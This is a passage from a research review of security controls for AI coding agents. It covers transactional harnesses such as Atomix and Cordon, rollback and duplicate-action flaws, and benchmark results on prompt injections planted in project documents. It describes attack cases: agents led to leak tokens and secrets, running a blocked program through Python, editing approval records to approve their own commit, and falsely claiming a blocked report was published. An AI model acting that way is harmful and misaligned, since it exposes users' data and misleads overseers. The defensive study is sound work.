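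Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested a narrower design that protects only files. The harness runs commands on a safe list directly and blocks those on a forbidden list. Before running any other command, it copies the project. If the command reports a failure, it restores the copy; otherwise it keeps the changes and discards the copy.

The design worked in all 20 attempts in each of four categories: safe commands, forbidden commands, failed changes and valid changes. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds. However, the measured time to install a package rose about 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Most of the extra time came from copying the 250 MB project, so a larger project would take longer.

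The greater weakness is that each transaction covers one command and is rolled back only if that command reports a failure. If the shop's clean-up routine deletes a folder of real invoices and finishes without an error, the harness treats the command as a success and discards the copy.

### A trip with three kinds of effect

No single method can undo everything, so a harness has to treat different actions differently. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a trip by holding a refundable flight, reserving a hotel that charges for cancellation, and sending a confirmation email. Their system, Atomix, uses a small piece of software for each tool, called an adapter, to identify which class of effect an action has.

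| Action | Class of effect | During the task | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a refundable flight | Reversible | Runs at once and returns the airline's real reply | The hold stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Reserve a hotel | Reversible at a cost | Runs at once and returns the hotel's real reply | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, and the hotel keeps a fee |
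| Send a confirmation email | Irreversible | Waits, while the agent receives a notice that the email is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

Some actions, such as writing a local file, could run immediately but are easy to delay. Atomix can hold these back too, and discarding them leaves nothing to clean up.

### How Atomix decides when to settle

In most harnesses, an action becomes final when the tool returns. Atomix separates a tool call's execution from its settlement, when Atomix either makes the call's effects permanent or undoes them.

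While the agent works, the adapters record what it reads and what it may change. Once all its calls have returned, the harness "seals" the transaction, so that nothing can join it. Atomix then checks whether earlier work on the same things has finished. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that gives its place in the order. For each resource *r*, such as one hotel reservation, the harness keeps a marker *f*(*r*), which it raises to *e*(*T*) only after every earlier transaction involving *r* has finished. *T* can commit only when

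*f*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* reads or changes.

Atomix also counts the committed changes to each resource. Suppose two agents read the same reservation, and one changes the date while the other is still planning. When Atomix checks the slower agent's transaction, the count is higher than when that agent read the reservation. Atomix then aborts the transaction and retries it with the new date, so the slower agent can't overwrite the change without having seen it.

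Developers can add a final check that the result makes sense. If the transaction passes this check, Atomix sends the email and accepts the bookings as final. If it fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels each booking before any others it depends on. Other people may have seen the bookings in the meantime, because the airline and the hotel cannot hold them as provisional for Atomix.

### What the Atomix tests measured

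The main test used simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if it left no stray or duplicate effects. With a 30% chance of a fault on each call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%). A simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the task finished 16 (53%), a statistical tie. The other six methods finished 0–7% cleanly.

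The methods differed more when the action was sending an email. In 500 attempts where a failure meant the email should not have been sent, Atomix sent none, checkpoint and replay sent 200, and compensation alone sent 400 because it could not unsend an email. Atomix also sent all 500 valid emails. Two older transaction methods did equally well after the researchers wrote code for them to handle email, so Atomix's main advantage over them was that each new tool needs less code.

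These tests covered accidents and agents interfering with each other, but they don't show that Atomix can detect a harmful task. When an agent made 22 changes that were wrong in substance, Atomix committed them all. It blocked them only after the researchers added a final test for that kind of mistake. Atomix also relies on correct labels. In the email test, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out when the adapter didn't label the email as irreversible.

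### How Cordon follows a secret to Slack

Atomix leaves the judgement of content to an added test, whereas judging the content of a whole task is Cordon's main purpose. It handles a task in these steps:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call and attaches it to the task's transaction.
2. It applies changes to local files in a shadow copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but the real files stay the same.
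3. It puts outward actions, such as messages and service requests, in a queue called the outbox.
4. It records each result and which earlier results it came from.
5. At the end, it checks the changes, the queued actions and their origins against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.
6. If the transaction passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the queued actions. If not, it discards both. It can also hold one action for the user's approval.

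Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads a log that contains an API key, writes a summary of the failures, drafts a note on the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is normal for the job, and redaction could miss the key if the Slack message contains it in a different form.

Cordon records that the Slack message came from a summary and that the summary came from a log. Because the log contains a secret, Cordon marks the summary as secret-derived, even if the summary omits the secret. The message waits in the outbox. During validation, Cordon traces the message back to the log and checks whether the agent may send secret-derived material to that channel. If not, Cordon aborts the transaction without sending the message.

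The rule tracks where text came from, not what it means, so over-tainting is a problem here too. The rule would stop even a summary that left out the key, unless someone had authorised the channel. The record also has to be complete, because if Cordon misses the link between the log and the summary, the rule won't make it hold the message.

The same method would suit the auditor case. The record would show that the report came from raw invoice rows, and validation could check that source against the user's restriction.

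### Cordon's test on 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows with an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14 of these violations, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the harm was done, while Cordon stopped all 45.

The test's design makes these results less decisive than they look. The researchers built the workflows themselves by crossing nine categories of defence with five kinds of risk, including writes to sensitive files, secrets that leave in altered form, and mass deletion. They used simplified adapters that reproduce what each category of defence can observe, not real products. They ran each workflow against the adapter for its own category, so the figure of 14 is a sum over nine defences tested separately. It doesn't show how many workflows a sandbox, a classifier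 and a filter would stop together.

The rules that Cordon enforces also helped define what counted as a violation. A perfect score therefore shows that Cordon applies its own rules correctly to these cases, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the rules cover the harm users care about. For example, Cordon stopped a mass deletion because the number of files exceeded a limit, but an agent that deleted one irreplaceable file might stay below that limit. The researchers also don't report any attacks designed by someone who knew how Cordon works.

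Cordon doesn't seem to stop the agent from doing ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, a standard benchmark, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a standard test of command-line tasks, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

The effect on speed depends on whether you count the time spent waiting for approval. Without that time, tasks took 24.6–27.9% less time than in plain execution. With it, the result varied with the approval policy:

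| Approval policy | Mean task time | Change from plain execution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain execution, no Cordon | 25.55 s | – |
| Approve every risky action | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| Approve some and reject others | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
| Reject every risky action | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

All these times come from the risky workflows, where Cordon often saves time by ending a run early. They are weak evidence of how long a harmless task would take, because it has to run to the end.

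In 15 scripted trials with no model calls, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a failed step, excluding the work of preparing the shadow copy. The full sequence of failed step, rollback and check took about 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for two simple git commands. But the git commands left a median of 73 differences behind, mostly because git doesn't restore untracked files. The agent could resume properly in all 15 trials with Cordon and in none with those commands. A more thorough git clean-up removed the differences but still failed 3 of 15 trials because git hadn't restored a file's permissions.

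To save time, Cordon's prototype leaves some folders out of its snapshots, such as .git, which holds a project's history, and node_modules, which holds installed JavaScript libraries.

### The failing test as one transaction

A harness like Cordon would put the shop agent's edits in a shadow copy, run the test there, and hold the push in the outbox. If the faulty clean-up routine tried to delete invoices in the project folder, it would delete only the shadow copies, and the developer could discard the whole task.

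Cordon's prototype blocks network access for commands by default, so the seventh call would probably fail before any validation. The planted line in AGENTS.md is a better test of the transaction itself. Under one of Cordon's rules, untrusted input can't justify a change to a sensitive file unless validation allows it. If the developer has listed AGENTS.md as sensitive, and Cordon has recorded that the line came from the documentation page, the transaction would fail before the push.

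The rounding module is an ordinary file, and the agent was supposed to edit it after reading the page. If the page had led the agent to add a subtle backdoor there, the record of origins would look the same as for a legitimate repair. Someone would still have to read or test the code to find the backdoor.

### When the agent needs a real reply

A notice that an email is queued is usually enough, because the agent seldom needs an answer before its next step. Other actions return something the agent needs to continue, such as the address of a rented cloud server, without which it can't install anything there. The harness can let such an action run and compensate later, for example by telling the provider to shut the server down, as Yan suggests. If the agent needs the result of an action that can't be undone, the harness has to ask someone or commit before the task is complete.

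Committing in stages avoids the wait but weakens the main argument for transactions. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a transaction should normally cover one phase of an agent's work rather than a whole long job. In the auditor case, the agent might copy the invoice rows in one phase and send the report in the next. Unless the harness had kept the record from the first transaction, a check on the second would show only a permitted report going to a permitted person.

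The harness also can't queue a request for a web page until the end of the task, because the agent needs the page now. If the request's address contains the shop's deployment token, neither rollback nor compensation can recall the token. A transactional harness still needs egress control for requests it can't queue.

Releasing several actions at the end of a task can also fail partway. If a task ends with two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that a harness can't prevent this without help from the services that receive the actions. Atomix records which actions went out and reports a partial commit.

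### Changes between check and commit

A check shows only that an action was acceptable when the check ran. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies cases where an agent reads something in one step and acts on it in a later one, after an attacker or another program has changed it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, an agent might confirm that a file contains only public information, but someone could add a password before the agent publishes it.

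The flaw needs at least two dependent steps, so the study's benchmark excludes tasks with a single tool call. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the benchmark has 66 tasks. Combining three defences (rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between check and use) reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. The review also cites a study that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change after an agent plans a click but before it clicks.

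Transactions can make the gap longer, because a queued action may wait until the end of a long task. The remedy is to check again just before releasing the action. Atomix does this with its count of changes, and Cordon confirms that the staged files still match its record. But Atomix counts only changes that pass through its own adapters. If a person changes a hotel reservation on the hotel's website, the count stays the same and the agent's outdated plan can still commit.

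The service that receives the action is often in a better position to check. Code hosts normally refuse a push if someone else has added commits to the branch since the agent last fetched it. The agent then has to fetch the new commits before it tries again.

### Repeated actions after a restore

Many harnesses let a user return an agent to an earlier checkpoint after an error. If the agent acted on an outside service after that checkpoint, it may repeat the action. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and sends another $500.

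Banks and other services use a unique reference for each request to avoid processing it twice. If a program loses its connection and resends a request, the service recognises the reference and ignores the repeat. But a restored agent may generate a new reference when it repeats a payment request, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to choose its words as predictably as possible doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

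The researchers tested Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did. The sample is small, but the cause is clear. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks, including emails that CrewAI sent twice. An attacker could exploit this. If Bob controls a service that the agent contacts after paying him, he can send a reply that crashes the agent and collect the payment again.

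A harness that queues outside actions until commit avoids many of these repeats, since a restore before commit discards the queue. A crash while the harness is releasing the queue is harder to handle, because the harness may have no record of whether the last action arrived. Cordon resends that action only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for someone to review. A payment might then never go out, but the user can find and correct a recorded failure more easily than an unnoticed duplicate.

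Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that survives a restore. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the harness returns the old result instead of running the call again. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the harness blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a call or be deceived. Little other work covers rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

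A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just before it used the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In the test, this attack worked both times when the service checked only that the token was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt, because rewinding the agent doesn't change a list stored outside the agent's harness.

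## Where the views disagree, and what tests of real harnesses show

Developers could combine all six kinds of protection, but each takes effort to set up and can interfere with legitimate work, so they have to choose which to rely on. Supporters of the different protections disagree on three points: whether it is better to stop an attack when the model reads the planted text or when the agent acts on it, whether a limit covers every way the agent could cause the effect it is meant to prevent, and how large a drop in completed work is acceptable in exchange for protection.

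### Reading or acting

The argument for stopping an attack at the reading stage is that the attack starts there. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces nearly all the attacks in its tool-use category to tool output that enters the model's context with no indication of how far to trust it. A model that resists planted instructions can also prevent harm that the task's own permissions would allow. A limit on actions, however, works even if nobody recognises the planted text.

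A test could settle this by having attackers who adapt to each defence target the same model on the same tasks, first with only a reading defence, then with only limits on actions, and then with both. It would have to count harm done within the task's permissions separately. If the reading defence alone kept all harm near zero after many attempts, limits on actions would add little protection against injection, though they would still matter for mistakes and malicious libraries.

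*Silent Egress* (2026) made a small comparison of this kind, with 30 runs for each defence and attacks that apparently stayed fixed. Without a defence, the agent sent data out in every run. An instruction to treat web content as data cut that to two-thirds. Limits on network addresses worked when the attacker's address was clearly outside what the policy allowed, and with every defence on, the agent never tried to send the data. A line in the prompt is about the weakest reading defence, so the result is little evidence about a model trained to resist.

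### Other routes to a blocked effect

A rule that blocks one command may still allow another that does the same thing. People who favour rules and classifiers can accept some gaps like this, because an agent doing an ordinary job usually has no reason to look for them. Advocates of confinement don't accept them and want the operating system to enforce the limit.

Testing whether an attacker can cause a forbidden effect, rather than whether the harness blocks a particular command, would show who is right. A tester would choose something to protect, such as a file of signing keys, let an attacker use every tool and interpreter in the harness, and then check whether the file had changed. If rules about commands held up in such tests, most developers wouldn't need a sandbox for that purpose.

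### The price in finished work

Part of this disagreement is about values. A bank and a hobbyist can look at the same figures and reasonably accept different losses.

Settling the factual part of the disagreement requires a test that runs every control on the same sample of ordinary tasks, with and without attacks. The test should measure the share of runs in which the agent finished the job and the attack failed, which *Beyond the Payload* (2026) calls the Safe-Useful Rate. Separate averages for task completion and attack success can hide how low this share is. When users in that study asked agents to run a project's tests, the agents succeeded in 68.7% of runs, but they succeeded without also carrying out the attack in only 34.9% of runs.

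### What 40 harnesses offer by default

HarnessSecurity-Bench, released in October 2026, is relevant to all three disagreements because it tests controls that real products already have. Zhu and colleagues first surveyed 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, as they stood at the end of August. They identified ten controls. Three language models and two researchers then independently rated whether each harness had each control. At least three of the five had to agree on a rating, and the researchers settled the 18 cases where they didn't.

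Of 400 combinations of product and control, the survey confirmed the control in 205, found it absent in 83 and left 112 unresolved. An unresolved rating means that the evidence was missing or contradictory, so the product may still have the control. The survey left 53% of the closed-source combinations unresolved, compared with 16% of the open-source ones. Customers can't tell from the public evidence whether a closed-source harness filters injections, because all 13 of those ratings are unresolved.

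Of the 205 confirmed controls, 109 are off by default, but that count makes the defaults look less safe than they are. One of the ten types of control is auto-approve, which removes a protection when it is on, and 26 of the 30 harnesses that offer it leave it off. Another 30 of the 109 are read-only modes, in which an agent can hardly write code. Excluding auto-approve and read-only modes, 53 of 144 confirmed controls (37%) are off by default.

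Defaults differ considerably among the six harnesses that the team later tested. "Fixed" means the control is on and no documented setting turns it off.

| Control | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | gptme | Qwen Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Off | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Path restriction | On | On | Fixed | On | Off | Fixed |
| Command allowlist | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |
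| Permissions for MCP tools | On | On | Off | On | On | On |
| Injection filter | Fixed | Unresolved | Fixed | On | Unresolved | Absent |
| Project trust | On | On | On | Absent | Off | On |

Project trust means the harness treats a project's own settings and instructions differently until the user marks the project as trusted. No two of the six harnesses have the same defaults, and only Codex isolates the network by default.

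Defaults also change quickly. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (June 2026) describes Claude Code as read-only until the user authorises a write. That stopped being true for many users in August, when auto mode became the default.

### How the benchmark works

The second part of the study tests nine of the ten controls, leaving out audit logs because they record actions without stopping them. It uses 23 programming tasks, two to four for each control. Every task combines a legitimate request with planted material meant to make the agent do something else.

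In one task, the user asks for a program that retries failed jobs. The maintenance documents falsely describe emptying a job queue as necessary, and the release documents contain an instruction to upload a build token. Nine checks cover the legitimate work and five cover the attack. The checks examine files, databases and what simulated servers received, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have done the work.

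Zhu and colleagues ran each task ten times in each harness with the control off and ten times with it on, where the harness allowed both settings. All 2,500 trials used the same model, GLM-5.2. The attack success rate is the share of attack checks that showed the attacker's intended effect, and utility is the share of checks on the legitimate work that passed. One trial can include several attack checks, so it can count as several successful attacks.

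| Control | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
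| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Auto-approve runs the other way from the rest, because turning it on removes a check.

The rows can't be used to rank the controls, because each control faced different tasks and attacks. The denylist appears to perform best, with almost no successful attacks and higher utility, but the whole improvement comes from one of its two tasks, where the attack copied a signing key into a report. In the other task, the attack never worked even with the list off. Utility rose partly because a report containing the key also failed a check on the legitimate work. Read-only mode had little to prevent, since only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it.

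Every trial contained an attack, so the utility figures don't show how a control affects utility when there is no attack. Results also vary by model. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) ran the same attacks on three generations of Google's Gemini Flash, and the success rate rose from 72.9% to 79.4% to 84.5% as the models became more capable. Anthropic's system cards, however, report falling rates for some of its newer models. GLM-5.2's rates therefore can't be generalized to other models, and a control's benefit could also vary by model.

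The benchmark also leaves out three of the six views, since its ten controls include no credential broker, no permissions derived from the user's request and no transactions. CapScope and Cordon did well in their designers' tests, but no study has yet tested them on these tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark either, although the task packages and utility checks are public.

### Approval and injection filters

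Turning on auto-approve raised attack success in all six harnesses. When it was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests by fixed criteria. The 29.2% attack success rate therefore applies to that reviewer, and a person might do better or worse, especially after hundreds of requests.

The average also hides very different results:

| Harness with auto-approve off | Attack success | Utility | Change in utility when auto-approve is on |
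|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 0.0% | 50.0% | +44.6 points |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 60.8% | +32.3 points |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 94.6% | +2.3 points |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 94.6% | −0.8 points |
| gptme | 45.0% | 66.9% | +30.8 points |
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 95.4% | +0.8 points |

Gemini CLI with a reviewer stopped nearly every attack and lost almost no legitimate work. Codex stopped few attacks with the same reviewer and model. The difference probably depends on which actions each harness sends for review, since a reviewer can't refuse an action it never receives. Harnesses also differ in what happens when nobody can answer a permission prompt. According to *Harness Engineering*, a background sub-agent in Claude Code can't show a prompt, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs one.

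The benchmark has only one paired test of an injection filter, in the open-source harness gptme. Of 60 attack checks, 16 succeeded with the filter off and 14 with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter adds a warning when it finds explicit injection phrases in tool output, but the planted texts read like ordinary steps in the job.

The other harnesses each had only one setting to test. GitHub Copilot has no filter, and 13.3% of attack checks succeeded against it. Gemini CLI has a filter that users can't turn off, and 30.0% succeeded. Copilot's lower rate comes from the many other differences between the two harnesses, not from its lack of a filter. Those differences can outweigh the effect of a filter of this kind.

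The benchmark's results support limiting what an agent can do over protecting it as it reads, but the benchmark doesn't test the strongest protection for reading. It compares a phrase filter with controls as blunt as cutting off the network, and it uses the same model throughout. Settling the question would require testing a model trained to resist injections in the same harnesses.

### One control, six results

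Path restriction is the clearest example of how much a control can vary between products. The setting has roughly the same purpose in each, to keep the agent's reads or writes within permitted folders. In these tasks, the planted steps led the agent to write or delete files outside those folders through helper actions.

| Harness | Successful attack checks, restriction off | Successful attack checks, restriction on |
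|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gptme | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Code | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen Code | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Gemini CLI | Can't be turned off | 38 of 40 |
| GitHub Copilot | Can't be turned off | 36 of 40 |

The restriction stopped every attack in two harnesses and almost none in the other four, so the overall figure of 46.9% is not representative of any of them.

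A likely reason is that the harnesses apply the rule in different places. Codex's limit is part of its operating-system sandbox, so it also covers programs that the shell starts. If a harness checks only the paths that the model gives to its file-editing tools, it can't control what a helper program writes. In the shop example, this check would stop the agent from opening the real invoices in an editor, but the faulty clean-up routine could still delete them when the test runs.

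A user couldn't learn this from the settings menu. Zhu and colleagues ask vendors to publish what each control covers in each version and to show users which settings are in force. Both would help, but the table suggests that buyers also need test results, because a restriction that is on and can't be turned off may still protect very little.

### Permitted tools that reach the blocked effect

Command allowlists have a similar gap. They halved attack success with almost no loss of utility, but the result again depended on the harness, from 18.3% in Qwen Code to 95.0% in gptme. In one Qwen Code trial, the harness refused to run a planted checking program. The agent finished the legitimate work and then ran the same program through the Python interpreter, which was on the allowlist. The trial passed every check on the legitimate work, and every attack check also succeeded. In another trial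 of the same task, the agent finished the job without running the program, so the work didn't require it.

Removing Python from the list would close this route, but many projects need Python. The limit therefore has to apply to the running program, as advocates of confinement argue.

Permissions for MCP tools show the same pattern across tasks. In two of the three tasks, the attack needed a tool that the job didn't. Restricting the tools cut successful attack checks in those two from 100 of 120 to 10 of 120, and all ten remaining successes were in gptme. In the third, planted business records encouraged the agent to delete protected evidence and change company policies, and the tools it was allowed to keep could still do some of this. The restriction made little difference there, reducing successful attack checks from 196 of 240 to 185. To prevent the rest, the harness would also have needed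 rules about which records a tool may change.

Marking a project as untrusted also worked only against some attacks. Gemini CLI refused to start, which accounts for the entire loss of utility in that row. In the other four harnesses, utility stayed at 100% and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. But the attack through the project's instruction file succeeded in all 40 trials in these harnesses, even when the project was marked as untrusted. Perhaps the agents read the file on their own, as they could any other file in the folder.

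Other tests support setting limits below the level of commands. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, one class of attack succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks without protection and in 19 of 30 with a filter on the command's text. The filter didn't help because the model rewrote the commands it blocked. A limit in the operating system's kernel stopped all of these attacks, however the model wrote the commands.

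An operating-system limit can also have gaps if it covers the wrong programs. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested 74 attacks, all of which succeeded without a defence. An allowlist that checked paths, programs and network hosts by name stopped 8. A sandbox around the agent's commands did not stop another 8, in which the agent planted files that the developer later ran outside the sandbox. The attacks in both studies come from researchers who were also presenting a defence, so the counts may overstate how well it works, but the failures are consistent with what Zhu and colleagues found in products they didn't build.

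### Why network isolation cost so much

Network isolation nearly eliminated successful attacks but lowered utility by 24.5 points. Almost all of the loss came from utility checks that needed the network, where the number passing fell from 163 of 180 to 2. Checks of code on the local machine hardly changed, from 437 of 480 passing to 436.

One task shows how isolation can stop an attack and lower utility for the same reason. The agent had to repair a project's dependency list and install the dependencies from a package registry. Installation also started a planted program that sent data to the attacker. With isolation on in Claude Code, the agent couldn't reach the registry, so it never downloaded the package and the planted program never ran. The attack failed every time, and utility fell from 96% to 76%.

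If the sandbox had allowed connections only to the registry, the installation might have gone ahead without the data reaching the attacker's server, provided that server was at a different address. The benchmark didn't test this narrower rule.

The closest evidence is *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which measured how restrictions affect performance when there is no attack. The study ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points under the strictest policy, which limited network access to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

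Part of that loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from removing administrator rights, which lowered success to 66.9% even with the network and file system still open. The network list on its own made only one task impossible. For most of the other tasks that relied on a blocked site, the agent could get an equivalent file from a permitted one.

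Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure security, so their results don't show that an address list gives the security of isolation with a much smaller performance loss. A list of 205 domains that includes public package sites gives an attacker more places to send data than no connection at all. Their tasks also differ from those in HarnessSecurity-Bench, so subtracting one study's loss from the other's would be meaningless. The two studies do support the conclusion that the loss depends heavily on how well the rule fits the job.

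### Predicting the loss

Davidovich and colleagues also found a way to predict which tasks agents will fail more often under a strict policy. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, and the team replayed these solutions under the strictest policy before looking at any agent's results. For 50 tasks, the reference solution still worked, and agents' success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For another 32, the reference solution broke, but the team could write a different one that obeyed the policy. Agents' success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could similarly replay a few dozen recent jobs under a proposed policy, which would cost much less than discovering the problem after applying the policy to every agent.

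Strict policies can raise the cost of tasks as well as the number that fail. Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most points, and its cost rose by 21%. In two tasks the team studied closely, agents that met a blocked route nearly always built a workaround, such as compiling a set of tools from source, and the median cost roughly tripled. The agents learned about a limit only when an action failed, so describing the limits at the start might reduce waste.

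In HarnessSecurity-Bench, path restriction in gptme stopped every attack and lowered utility by only 2.2 points, but the model's input grew from about 180 million tokens to 602 million over the same tasks. With the same protection, Codex's input grew by about a fifth.

### Controls in combination

Zhu and colleagues turned one control on or off at a time, so their results don't show what two controls do together. Tests of combinations show that adding a control doesn't always help.

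Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a guard that checks proposed tool calls, a sandbox without network access, and a mediator. The mediator, much like the shop's credential broker, runs outside the sandbox and sends requests that the guard has approved. The main set had 300 runs on small coding tasks, some with planted instructions and some without.

| Configuration | Harm in attacked runs | Harmless tasks completed |
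|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with the mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets in each request | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm but also blocked every harmless task that needed the network. The mediator restored those tasks and brought back some of the harm. It checked where a request was going but not what it contained, so when planted text added a secret to a report for the approved service, the mediator delivered the secret with the report. The search caught requests containing a whole line from the secrets file but missed a secret value copied without the rest of its line.

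Singh and Srinivasa then tried a stricter rule that let through only one approved message. In a 12-run test, it stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break in a different form. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report. A version that accepted equivalent line breaks delivered both legitimate reports and still stopped both attacks. This approach works for a fixed status message, but a rule for a free-text summary or a code change would be far harder to write.

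These small tests used one locally run model, attacks that didn't adapt, and two repeats of each task. Both failures of the search came from the same task. The tests are too limited to establish a general failure rate, but one delivered secret is enough to prove that approving an address doesn't cover the contents of what is sent there.

Sometimes two controls do depend on each other. In *Names Are Not Objects*, a broker checked the agent's requests and caught all but two of the attacks that went through it, either blocking them or referring them to a person. Without a sandbox to force the agent to go through the broker, all ten attacks that avoided the broker succeeded. The agent's process could even edit the approval records to approve its own commit.

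A convenience setting can also undo a strong control. *ParseGap* (2026) found that a read-only sandbox in Codex CLI 0.171.0, used alone, prevented every lasting file change in its tests, but that commands matching an allow rule could run outside the sandbox. If the shop's developer used that version and added a rule to avoid prompts for her test command, the invoice test could run outside the sandbox. She would have to repeat her harmless test of a forbidden write with the rule in place, because the earlier result would no longer apply.
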